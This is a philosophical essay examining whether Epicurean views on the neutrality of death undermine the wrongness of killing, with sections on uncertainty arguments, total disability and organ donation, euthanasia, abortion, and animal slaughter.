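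Burkhardt's other argument starts from the claim that killing a dust mite does not wrong it, which seems as certain as the claim that killing a person does wrong them. If both claims are true, some morally relevant difference between people and mites must make it wrong to kill people but not mites. He concludes that the wrongness of killing people needs a justification after all, and so is not a basic certainty.

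This conclusion goes too far. Native speakers can be certain that one sentence is grammatical and another is not without being able to state the rule that separates them, even though there is a rule and linguists have good reason to look for it. Similarly, Burley could accept that something distinguishes people from mites and remain certain before he knows what it is. Sasaki suggests that the difference is harm, since killing a mite or breaking a desk harms nobody, and thinks Burley underestimates how closely wrongness depends on harm. But people also differ from mites and desks in having plans and a will of their own, so the comparison does not settle whether harm is what matters.

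Burley's reply therefore partly succeeds. If he is right, an Epicurean who cannot explain why killing is wrong need not conclude that it is permissible. But the reply requires rejecting premise 3, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and Burley does not explain what complaint the hermit could have. Burkhardt adds that certainty alone cannot explain why killing may be permissible in self-defence or to save a larger number of people, whereas an account of what makes killing wrong could show how those cases differ.

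### Burkhardt's argument from uncertainty

In *Death is Nothing! A Defense of Epicureanism*, Burkhardt (2020) argues that death cannot be bad for those who die and that this has less unpleasant consequences for ethics than people suppose. In an article on killing from the same period, he tries to find a victim-affecting reason not to kill (one based on the victim's own interests) that even an Epicurean has. He adapts an argument that Michael Huemer used to defend the existence of objective moral truths.

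The argument relies on a distinction between objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and subjective reasons, which depend on your evidence. In Huemer's example, a thirsty man called Thurston has strong evidence that the glass in front of him contains water, but it contains odourless petrol. He has a subjective reason to drink it but no objective reason. In Burkhardt's moral example, a hungry child asks for a bite of your peanut butter sandwich, and you have good but misleading evidence that the child has a severe peanut allergy. You have a subjective reason not to share the sandwich, though sharing it would do no harm.

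The argument then runs:

1. If we knew that Epicureanism was false, we would have a subjective, pro tanto, victim-affecting reason not to kill anyone.
2. Given our evidence, Epicureanism could be false.
3. If both of these are true, we already have such a reason.
4. So we have a subjective, pro tanto, victim-affecting reason not to kill anyone.

The first premise is easy to accept, at least for victims whose lives are worth living, and Burkhardt assumes that all lives are. If we knew that death harmed people, we would know that killing harmed them, and their interest in avoiding harm would count against killing them. The second premise is only that nobody has conclusively proved Epicureanism. Burkhardt points out that critics can hardly object to this, because a conclusive proof would let Epicureans ignore every objection to their view, including the critics' own.

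The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on the principle that if knowing something would give you a reason to act, then having some evidence for it gives you some reason to act. Burkhardt illustrates this with a birthday party. Paulo is blindfolded and holding a bat, and his friends are urging him to hit the piñata. His friend Dolores is somewhere nearby. If he knew that his swing would injure her, he would have a reason not to swing. He does not know this, but he cannot rule it out, so he already has some reason not to swing. If he hears her voice from the far end of the garden, that reason becomes weaker but does not disappear, and his wish to hit the piñata may outweigh it.

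If Dolores is in fact out of reach, swinging the bat would not harm her. Paulo still has a reason to hold back for her sake, because she has an interest in not being hit, whether or not he is about to hit her. Burkhardt thinks the same is true of murder. The hermit had an interest in avoiding harm, and the stranger could not be certain that killing him would be harmless. So the stranger had a reason, for the hermit's sake, not to kill him, even if Epicurus was right and the killing did not harm him.

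The stranger can be unsure about a philosophical theory just as Paulo can be unsure where somebody is standing, even though the theory is presumably either true in every possible situation or false in every one. Similarly, an engineer who suspects a mistake in the calculations for a bridge has a reason to keep it closed, even if the arithmetic later turns out to be correct.

The argument bears on premise 3 of the hermit argument only if "wrong" means subjectively rather than objectively wrong. An act can be reckless without making anyone worse off, as when Paulo swings wildly and misses, so the premise is false on the subjective reading. A welfarist can accept this and still condemn the killing without mentioning rights or respect, by holding that we should act on the *expected* effects on welfare.

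### How strong is the reason?

Suppose an Epicurean thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that death harms those who die by depriving them of a good future. The hermit would lose 60 units if it does. If the strength of a reason scales with credence, meaning how confident one is, the Epicurean's reason not to kill him has a strength of

$$0.1 \times 60 = 6.$$

Burkhardt finds this kind of scaling plausible but says his argument does not depend on it. The reason might instead have its full strength whenever the credence is above some threshold, which could even be zero.

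| Credence that death harms | Strength if it scales | Strength if the threshold is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 10% | 6 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 60 |

When the runaway train threatens Young and Old, who would lose 120 and 0.5 units, scaling gives the Epicurean a reason of strength 12 to spare Young and one of strength 0.05 to spare Old. So even a strict Epicurean, if not quite certain of the theory, can send the train towards Old for the usual reason, that Young would lose more if death is harmful. Burkhardt similarly argues that if death might be harmful, five deaths might do more harm than one, so there is some reason to kill one person to save five, though the one person's rights may outweigh it.

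But 6 units is not much. If breaking someone's leg harms them by 1 unit, and nothing else counted, an Epicurean who had to choose between painlessly killing the hermit and breaking seven people's legs ought to kill the hermit. At a credence of 1 per cent, killing him would be less serious than breaking one leg. The argument also implies that the more convinced people are by Epicurus, the weaker their reason not to kill, so Burkhardt's dissertation would weaken that reason for anyone it persuaded.

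Burkhardt answers that subjective wrongness *should* vary with people's evidence, and that critics who call the reason weak concede that it exists. The original worry was that Epicureans had no victim-affecting reason against killing, and he set out only to show that they could have one. Both replies are fair. But the case of the hermit troubled people because an Epicurean seemed unable to condemn killing him, and a reason that seven broken legs would outweigh gives only weak grounds for condemning a murder.

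Setting the threshold at zero would make the reason strong, but it has a worse problem. Manhire reports that Moore thought nobody could refute the pessimist's claim that human life is on the whole an evil, and that if it were true, murder could be a good thing. Suppose we assign a 1 per cent chance to the hermit's remaining forty years being as bad for him as we expect them to be good. If we knew they would be that bad, we would have a reason to kill him for his own sake, so by Burkhardt's principle we have some reason to do so now. With scaling, that reason has a strength of 0.6 and is outweighed by the 6 units against killing him. With a threshold of zero, each side has 60 units, and the two reasons cancel out. Burkhardt avoids this by assuming that all lives are worth living, but he can't prove that any more than he can prove Epicureanism.

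### Sasaki's four objections

Sasaki thinks Burkhardt has the best Epicurean account of killing so far. It preserves the idea that killing is wrong partly because death is bad, and it avoids renaming the victim's loss, which Hershenov and Smuts seem to do. Even the most extreme Epicurean can use it. Sasaki still rejects it for four reasons.

Burkhardt inherits the harm-based account's problem with old and frail victims. They have little future to lose, so the mere possibility that the deprivation account is true gives us only a weak reason not to kill them. Burkhardt could appeal to a different theory of why death is bad whenever the deprivation account gives the wrong answer. But how much weight someone can give each theory depends on their evidence, which may not always favour the convenient one. Deprivation theorists who measure wrongness by harm can at least say that killing Young is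 a terrible wrong, whereas for an Epicurean with a small credence in the deprivation account, the reason not to kill Young is weaker too.

Sasaki adds that a threshold of zero would give dust mites too much protection. Nobody can completely rule out that mites have faint sensations and enjoy their lives, so we would have as strong a reason not to kill a mite as not to kill a person. This argument is not quite right, because Burkhardt thinks the strength of a subjective reason also depends on how much is at stake, and a mite with faint pleasures would have little to lose. But nobody can rule out that mites have lives as rich as ours, and with a threshold of zero that possibility would count in full. A threshold of, say, 5 per cent might exclude the mites and still protect the hermit from an Epicurean whose credence was 10 per cent, but it is hard to see what could justify that figure except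 that it gives the answers we want.

Sasaki also objects that uncertainty affects everyone. If Epicureans must consider that they might be wrong, so must their opponents, and a doctor deciding about euthanasia would have to allow that death might neither harm nor benefit the patient. Sasaki thinks this would cause needless confusion. In ordinary cases of killing, the uncertainty hardly matters. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that death harms people has a reason of strength 54 not to kill the hermit, compared with 60 if they were certain. Hard decisions may become harder, but doctors already have to act without knowing how long a patient will live or how much pain there will be. A principle isn't objectionable because it requires them to take their ignorance into account.

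Sasaki also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that we should believe in God because we stand to gain infinite happiness if God exists and to lose little if not. The wager may give us a reason to believe, but it doesn't show that God exists. Similarly, Burkhardt gives everybody a reason not to kill, whatever they think about death, so Sasaki doubts that he has defended Epicureanism in particular. The comparison is apt, but Burkhardt was answering the charge that Epicureans have no reason to spare the victim for the victim's own sake, not trying to show that Epicureanism is true. To answer that charge, it is enough to show that everyone has such a reason, since that includes Epicureans.

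The most serious objection is that Burkhardt defends Epicureans and not their theory. He shows that people who believe the theory have a reason not to kill, because they might be mistaken, but it does not follow that the theory itself is compatible with the wrongness of killing. One could answer that Epicureanism is a claim only about welfare, so Epicureans can still explain the wrongness of killing by people's authority over their own lives. That is a good defence of Epicureanism, but it does not use Burkhardt's argument.

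The difficulty is clearest if we remove the uncertainty. Once Paulo has taken off his blindfold and seen that Dolores is indoors, he may swing as hard as he likes. Suppose, similarly, that Epicurus was right and that the stranger found a conclusive proof of it on the way to the hermit's hut. The reason Burkhardt identified would disappear, and the hermit's interest in avoiding harm would give the stranger no reason to spare him. Burkhardt accepts that if Epicureanism is true, this interest provides no objective reason against the killing. Killing the hermit without the proof would then be wrong in the way that it is wrong to drive through a red light when nobody happens to be crossing.

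## Patients, fetuses and animals for whom death may be neutral, 2013 to 2025

Epicureans who write about murder usually want to show that they can still condemn it, and few of them would say that the stranger was free to kill the hermit. But several philosophers have argued that a patient with no abilities left, or an animal with no desire to live, loses nothing by dying, and some of them infer that we may kill such a patient or animal painlessly. Others have asked what happens to the arguments about abortion and euthanasia if death is neutral for everyone. In all these cases, a neutral death makes the killing permissible only if nothing except the victim's loss counts against it. The claim that nothing else counts is easy to overlook because most of the discussion is about the loss.

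### Betty, who has no abilities left

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller (2012), in *What makes killing wrong?*, argue that killing is wrong because it disables. In their example, Abe robs Betty and then shoots her in the head so that she cannot testify against him. The shot ends her life, and it also leaves her permanently unable to walk, talk, think, feel or do anything else. They call this second effect *total disability*. (A general anaesthetic takes away every ability too, but only for a short time.)

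Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller separate death from total disability to find out which makes the shooting wrong. Suppose that Betty survives and stays conscious, but can't control her body or even her thoughts. She sees random colours and shapes, feels neither pleasure nor pain, cannot think about anyone, and will never recover. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller think she is no better off than if she had died, and one of them finds it plausible that she is worse off. They conclude that Abe's original crime was wrong because it totally disabled her. If she is already totally disabled, killing her does her no further harm, and they infer that it does not wrong her either.

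On the deprivation account, death harms people by depriving them of the welfare they would have gone on to have. Betty would have had none, so dying now is neutral for her, though being shot deprived her of a great deal. Someone can therefore agree with Epicureans about Betty's death and still think that the hermit's death was a disaster for him.

The step from there to the conclusion that the killing is permissible depends on something like premise 3 of the hermit argument, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller try to trace every other explanation of why Abe acted wrongly back to harm. In their view, his intention was wrong because he intended to harm Betty, the right he violated was her right not to be harmed, and he showed disrespect by taking away her autonomy, which they also count as a harm.

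They don't quite keep to this. They say it would be wrong to kill Betty if she had left valid instructions to keep her alive in such a state, for the same reasons that it would be wrong to cremate someone who had asked to be buried. But cremating a corpse takes away nobody's autonomy. If it is still wrong, it seems that we can disrespect people without disabling them, and showing that Betty has nothing to lose does not settle whether we may kill her. They could say that ignoring her instructions harms her by thwarting a wish she once had, but then she would have something to lose.

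They also argue that one basic rule is simpler than two. Every moral code needs a rule against disabling people, since a code that banned only killing would allow Abe to blind Betty. They think a separate rule against killing then adds nothing. They doubt that anyone believes life itself is sacred, because weeds are alive and nobody objects to pulling them up.

In *Killing and disabling*, McMahan replies that a rule against *harming* would be simpler still. Someone who causes you mild pain for the rest of your life harms you without disabling you, so we would need a rule against harm anyway, and it would cover disabling too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller strengthen this reply by admitting that killing Betty could be wrong if her experiences were pleasant, even though she would have no abilities to lose.

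### Victims who can still do a little

In one respect their view treats people more equally than the harm-based account does. Suppose a man of 20 would live another fifty years and a man of 60 another ten, and both have the same abilities. McMahan points out that on their view the two killings are equally wrong, because killing either man would disable him to the same extent.

But the view is much less plausible when applied to people with severe disabilities. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller say that disabling someone is worse the more ability it takes away. If killing is wrong only because it takes away abilities, then killing someone is less wrong the less they can do. Suppose one adult has abilities worth 100 units, including 10 for sight, and another adult, who has profound physical and mental disabilities, has abilities worth 5. Killing the second would then be only half as wrong as blinding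 the first. McMahan adds that it might even be permissible to kill someone with very few abilities to save someone with many.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller expect this objection and offer five replies without choosing between them. They could accept the result and try to make it more palatable, or say that we can't measure abilities well enough to compare people. McMahan thinks we can compare them in extreme cases. The other three replies are that everyone above a low threshold has the same value, that equality and justice override differences in ability, and that we should honour people's abilities instead of promoting ability. McMahan objects that all three abandon the claim that disabling explains everything wrong with killing. He also rejects the last one because he thinks we owe respect to persons, not to their abilities.

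Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller also argue that their critics are no better off, because any theory with a rule against disabling has to treat some losses of ability as worse than others. This is true of disabling, but a separate rule against killing could still protect everyone equally, which is a good reason to have one. They answer that if killing is wrong because it takes away life, killing the young must be worse, because they have more life left. This is the problem of Young and Old again, and someone who grounds the rule in respect can deny that the amount of life matters.

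*Killing versus totally disabling* (2012) replies to the theory's critics and to less careful readers, including the American broadcaster Glenn Beck. It argues that it is wrong to kill people with profound disabilities, who usually have many valuable abilities left, and that the theory has surprising results only for people who are totally disabled. This answers anyone who thought the theory defended the murder of disabled people, but not McMahan, whose objection was about *how* wrong such a murder would be.

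### Taking organs from living patients

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller apply their view to organ donation. They think hospitals routinely break the *dead donor rule*, which forbids surgeons to take vital organs, such as the heart, from anyone who is still alive. Most vital organs come from patients with "brain death". On a ventilator, these patients' bodies still digest food, fight infections and heal wounds, and pregnant women in this condition have carried fetuses for up to three months. Other donors are patients whose hearts have stopped after doctors withdrew life support. Doctors typically declare them dead after two to five minutes, when resuscitation could often still restore their circulation for a while. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller conclude that the brain-dead patients are alive and that nobody knows whether the others are dead.

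If so, we must either stop these transplants or give up the rule. They would give up the rule, because the donors are totally disabled and lose nothing when surgeons remove their organs. They would still not let a healthy parent die to give a child a heart, since the parent has abilities to lose. They say their view makes euthanasia no easier to justify, because patients who might want it also have abilities left.

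The other commentators in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* liked this conclusion, though not always the argument for it. Driver (2013), in *On 'What makes killing wrong?'*, found the case for the view convincing. DeGrazia (2013), in *On the wrongness of killing*, agreed that the dead donor rule should go, but thought the account's practical implications were better justified than the account itself, because he thinks the best account of killing has mostly the same implications for human beings as this one.

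McMahan also accepts the conclusion about organs, but for a different reason. *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (McMahan 1995) argued that a person and a human organism are different things, so we need a separate account of death for each. On this view, a brain-dead patient's body can be alive although the person has gone. Surgeons who remove its heart kill an organism, but they take nothing from the person and disrespect nobody who is still there. McMahan's explanation does not depend on welfarism or on the claim that death is neutral, because nobody remains for whom the organism's death could be neutral. It would not apply to the imaginary Betty, who is still conscious.

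BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that a later paper in the same journal revived the harm-based argument for some patients. According to that paper, the argument avoids the dispute about how to define death, because what matters is whether dying would be a further harm.

In *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, Hol (2025) uses Epicurean ideas for a more limited purpose. He wants hospitals to take usable organs from dead bodies routinely, even if the dead person or the family objected. In Norway, his main example, doctors may not take organs from someone known to have refused, or from someone whose wishes are unknown if they can't reach any relatives. Hol argues that a corpse is a mere thing with no interests or rights, and that saving patients on waiting lists matters more than the family's feelings.

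Hol assumes that his donors are already dead, so his argument does not permit killing anyone. It also depends on more than Epicureanism. Even if nothing can harm the dead, a person who refused to be a donor was alive when refusing, and those who think we have authority over our own bodies may think it extends to what happens to them after death. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller seem to agree, since they would respect a request for burial.

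### Whether respect protects Betty

In *‘Total disability’ and the wrongness of killing*, Omelianchuk argues that Betty may still have her personhood to lose. He imagines Smith and Jones, who are in identical comas. Smith's hospital can reverse his coma, but Jones's cannot. If a comatose patient is a person only when his current hospital can restore the relevant abilities, then Smith is a person and Jones is not, but flying Jones to Smith's hospital would make him one again. Omelianchuk finds this absurd and suggests instead that being a person is essential to being human, so we remain persons even when we can no longer think or act like them.

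Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller can reasonably answer that Jones is not totally disabled, because doctors somewhere can reverse his condition, while nobody can reverse Betty's.

Omelianchuk's appeal to cannibalism is harder to dismiss. Eating Betty would disrespect her, even though it would take no ability from her. But eating a corpse would also be disrespectful, and we may still bury or burn corpses and, with permission, take their organs. The example therefore shows that we can wrong someone who has nothing to lose, but not that killing Betty would wrong her.

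If we respect people because they have authority over their own lives, whether it is wrong to kill Betty depends on what she decided before Abe shot her. If we respect them for being human, as Omelianchuk does, killing her is wrong whatever she decided. Ebert's account protects anyone who has experiences of any kind, so it would cover Betty while she can still see coloured shapes, but not a brain-dead donor.

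### Euthanasia without harm or benefit

Betty feels no pain and asks for nothing, whereas most debates about euthanasia concern patients who are suffering and want to die. James Stacey Taylor, a philosopher who applies Epicurean ideas to medical ethics, thinks Epicureanism removes an objection to killing such patients. If death never harms the one who dies, a doctor who ends a patient's life on request does not harm the patient by doing so.

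Skrzypek points out that Epicureanism also removes a reason in favour of killing. He uses "Mercy Intuition" for the common belief that ending the life of someone who is suffering with little chance of recovery does them a great good. This belief also supports ending some pregnancies in which the child would have a short and extremely painful life, and putting down pets in pain. Skrzypek denies that killing patients to end their pain benefits them, but not that suffering is bad for them or that relieving it is normally good for them.

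Skrzypek considers several ways to save the Mercy Intuition. One is to believe in a pleasant afterlife, but then anyone certain that their loved ones would go on to something better should apparently kill them at the first sign of trouble. Another is to say that the patient still exists as a corpse and is at peace, but Skrzypek doubts that anything can benefit a corpse. A patient's death may also benefit relatives who would otherwise have to watch the patient suffer, though killing the patient for their sake would hardly be merciful to the patient.

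Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, agrees that nobody can be better off dead. He imagines a woman who is reading *Murder on the Orient Express* while losing her sight. If she goes blind before the last chapter, she loses the chance to find out who did it, but he thinks she suffers no such loss if she dies before reaching it, because her desire to know disappears with her. Similarly, someone who dies with a terrible toothache does not get the relief they wanted. A defender of the deprivation account could reply that the woman has lost so much else that nobody mourns the missing chapter. If she would otherwise have lived just long enough to finish the book, it might seem a pity that she didn't.

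Ancient Epicureans may not have gone this far. Epicurus says that a wise man does not reject life, and that ordinary people are inconsistent because they dread death and then choose it as an escape. But Pavelich notes that Cicero's version of the Epicurean view allows us to leave a life that no longer pleases us, as we might leave a theatre.

A patient's remaining life might contain 30 more units of bad than good. Deprivation theorists think dying now would benefit her by that amount, while a strict Epicurean thinks it would leave her neither better nor worse off. If we add premise 3 to the Epicurean view, and nobody else is affected, it would not be wrong to kill her against her will. Nor would it be wrong to leave her in agony when she is begging for death and nothing else would relieve her, because living on does not make her worse off than dying would have. Few people on either side of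 the euthanasia debate would accept both results.

A respect-based view rules out killing a person against her will, even if death would not be bad for her. In *The Inviolateness of Life and Equal Protection*, Omelianchuk gives the example of an SS officer who shoots a distraught mother on her way to the gas chamber, twenty minutes before she would have watched her two children die. The officer surely wrongs her, even though he takes nothing good from her and may even spare her suffering.

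If respect means respecting people's decisions, the patient's request removes the objection. This gives strict Epicureans a case for voluntary euthanasia that doesn't depend on mercy. But the same case seems to apply equally to a healthy woman of twenty who sincerely asks to die. Most people would say that her doctor should refuse because she would lose a good life, but strict Epicureans can't give that reason.

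Omelianchuk argues that we should base respect on being a living human, not on choice. If only very ill people may ask to die, those who decide to live on have to justify that decision in a way that healthy people never do. On his view, surgeons may not remove vital organs from living donors even with their permission. This would presumably rule out voluntary euthanasia too, even when death would be neutral for the patient.

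Epicureans can distinguish the patient from the woman of twenty if they are wide welfarists, who count welfare without asking whether anyone is better or worse off. The patient's death means 30 fewer units of misery in the world, while the healthy woman's death means much less happiness. Pavelich similarly says that killing someone in severe agony can be good without being good for that person. Skrzypek allows this but thinks it is no longer an argument from mercy. I am not sure he is right. A doctor who ends a patient's life because every further hour would be terrible for her seems to be acting for her sake, even if she will not be there to enjoy the relief.

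### Fetuses and the Epicurean challenge to Marquis

Marquis argued that abortion is typically wrong for the same reason as murder, because it deprives the fetus of a future like ours. Christensen (2019), in *Abortion and deprivation*, answers with what she calls the Epicurean Challenge, which is that only an existing individual can be deprived of something, so if death annihilates us, nobody is left to be deprived. Marquis himself says, to avoid condemning contraception, that there can be no harm without an identifiable subject of harm. Christensen thinks there is no such subject after a death either.

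The obvious reply is that an aborted fetus existed, while the child that contraception prevents never did. McMahan makes the same point about death in general. A strict Epicurean will say that having existed is not enough for death to be bad for the one who dies, so the dispute depends on the no-subject argument and has little to do with fetuses.

Blackshaw and Rodger (2019), in *Meeting the Epicurean challenge*, object that Epicureanism is too counterintuitive to threaten Marquis. Epicureanism implies that murder is not wrong because of what the victim loses, and that a disease does not harm patients by shortening their lives, although preventing this is one of the main purposes of medicine. They quote Marquis's 1985 remark that most people who work on the ethics of killing set the Epicurean argument aside to get on with their work. This explains why he ignored the challenge, but it is not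 an answer to anyone who finds the argument convincing.

Their other reply is better. If killing adults is wrong because it prevents a benefit, as Hershenov thinks, or because death is less good than living on, as Smuts suggests, then killing a fetus seems to be wrong for the same reason. So an Epicurean who condemns murder on either ground is making Marquis's argument in different terms. Burkhardt's argument from uncertainty also applies to fetuses. If the mere chance that death is harmful gives us a reason not to kill the hermit, it gives us a reason not to kill a fetus, at least if the fetus is the same individual as the later person.

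Colgrove (2019) argues that Christensen's premises have implausible implications. He also argues that she looks for the deprivation in death, which is the outcome of killing, when the debate about abortion concerns acts of killing. This helps identify the victim, because the fetus exists while someone is killing it. But the act seems to deprive the fetus of its future only by causing its death, so Christensen can still ask whom that death deprives.

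Ekendahl argues in *Abortion and the Epicurean challenge* (2019) that the challenge fails however we interpret it. Christensen defends the challenge in *Continuing conversations about abortion and deprivation* (2019) against objections about whom death deprives and whether we should focus on the act or its result. She suggests that the ethics of killing may need an account of harm that does not rely on deprivation.

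Even if Christensen is right, she has not shown that abortion is permissible, and she doesn't claim to have. Her challenge applies equally to the hermit, so we need another explanation of why killing him is wrong. What follows for fetuses depends on that explanation. If killing is wrong because people have authority over their own lives, that reason doesn't cover fetuses, which have never decided anything. Ebert's account covers later-stage fetuses that can have experiences, and Omelianchuk's appeal to human nature seems to cover all fetuses. McMahan notes that on Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller's view, abortion is much less serious than murder because a fetus has few abilities to lose.

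The neutrality of death would by itself make abortion permissible only if welfare were all that mattered and an act could be wrong only by making someone worse off. On those assumptions, killing the hermit would be permissible too. Someone who holds that death is neutral for both but wants to treat the two cases differently needs a reason, independent of Epicurus, to respect the hermit that doesn't apply to a fetus. A wide welfarist can count the welfare that an abortion prevents, but must then also count the welfare that contraception prevents.

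Skrzypek's argument also affects some reasons for having an abortion. Parents sometimes end a pregnancy to spare the child a brief life of great pain. If he is right, the abortion does not spare the child anything.

### What a cow loses

Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, sets Epicurus aside. He takes for granted that death is usually bad for people and asks whether cows are an exception. His argument that they are not is short:

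1. Dying is bad for an individual if it lowers that individual's lifetime welfare, and not otherwise.
2. Dying lowers some cows' lifetime welfare.
3. So dying is bad for some cows.

Cows feel pleasure and pain, so the second premise seems safe as long as some cows have pleasant enough futures. But Christopher Belshaw rejects the first premise, claiming in a passage Bradley quotes that "a desire for life is necessary if death is to be bad". More exactly, he thinks the victim needs a *categorical* desire, Bernard Williams's term for a desire that does not depend on one's being alive. A bedridden woman who is tired of life may still want painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive to need them. If she dies in the night, her death frustrates none of her desires. Belshaw thinks cows have no desires of the kind that would make death bad for them.

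Bradley doubts that cows are like this woman. He imagines a cow walking towards some grass when a cannonball kills it instantly. The cow simply wanted the grass, without the condition that it still be alive. Conditional desires are more sophisticated than categorical ones, so anyone with a low opinion of cows' minds should be more reluctant to attribute conditional desires to them. Voorhoeve's Epicurean sage, who wants tomorrow to be pleasant only if she is there, presumably needed effort to acquire that desire.

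Bradley also argues that death can be bad for someone who has only conditional desires. Suppose a satisfied desire is worth 1 unit, a frustrated one −1, and one that death cancels 0. Death then leaves the victim 2 units worse off if it frustrates a desire that would have been satisfied, and still 1 unit worse off if it cancels that desire. The bedridden woman does not seem to lose even 1 unit, but Bradley thinks this is because she wants painkillers only to be free of pain, which dying also achieves. If she would have recovered her interest in life within a few days, dying tonight would be a misfortune for her, whatever she wants now.

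The argument counts against Voorhoeve as well as Belshaw. If his sage would have had a pleasant day tomorrow and been glad of it, it is hard to see how she loses nothing by cancelling her desire for such a day.

David Velleman rejects the second premise. He thinks how well a life goes depends partly on its story. For example, it is better to repair a failing marriage than to find equal happiness with someone new, because the effort you have already made is then not wasted. He also thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature that could never care about it. Cows can't care about their lives as wholes, so they have good and bad moments but no lifetime welfare for death to reduce.

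Bradley asks us to compare two futures for a cow, one in which it is tortured constantly until it dies and one in which it is happy and free. Velleman's view implies that neither future as a whole is better for the cow, which is very hard to believe. Bradley suggests that Velleman is right at most about values that depend on how the parts of a life fit together, such as redemption after failure. The happiness of a school class is good because each child's happiness is good, even if no child ever thinks about the class. A cow's good moments can add up in the same way, even if the cow never considers them together.

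*How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?* (Fuller, 2022) discusses a more radical argument, from Raymond Frey, that nothing can be bad for animals in a way that matters morally. Rust is bad for a tractor only in the sense that it makes the tractor work less well. Frey thinks that being harmed in a way that matters requires desires, which require beliefs, which require language. Fuller replies that wanting to sneeze doesn't seem to involve judging any sentence to be true, and that Frey's argument would also deny desires to human infants. She concludes that death can be very bad for animals, though it is generally worse for people.

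### Whether painless slaughter follows

Bradley thinks killing happy cows for hamburgers is bad for the cows, but he is careful not to draw a moral conclusion from this. He allows that it might still be permissible if cows have no moral status. Slaughter could also be wrong even if death were neutral for cows.

Ruth Cigman, whom Bradley discusses, thinks that death is not a misfortune for animals and that it is permissible to kill them painlessly, but not to make them suffer gratuitously. Her view requires a limited welfarism, on which only welfare matters in how we treat animals, whatever else matters in how we treat people. Many people who reject welfarism about people would accept it about animals. McMahan's two-tiered account treats animals in much the same way, though McMahan believes that death is bad for cows, if less bad than for us.

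Ebert would object to painless slaughter even if death were neutral for the cow, because cows have experiences. Omelianchuk bases respect on having a rational human nature, which gives cows no similar protection. Contracts and consent do not protect cows either, as Hermarchus said.

A total utilitarian might object that killing a cow prevents whatever pleasure it would have had, even if death is not bad for the cow. The farmer can reply with the replaceability argument, that breeding another cow makes up for the lost pleasure, but the case for slaughter then depends on the replacement rather than on whether death is neutral.

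These arguments all concern the painless killing of animals that have lived well. Nobody in the debate thinks a neutral death would excuse what an animal suffers beforehand.

Bradley points out that Belshaw's condition, on which death is bad only for those with categorical desires, implies that death is not bad for babies. Someone who cites the condition to defend slaughter therefore needs a different reason not to kill a baby painlessly. Appealing to the parents' grief would not protect an orphan, and appealing to the baby's future would require explaining why a calf's future does not count.
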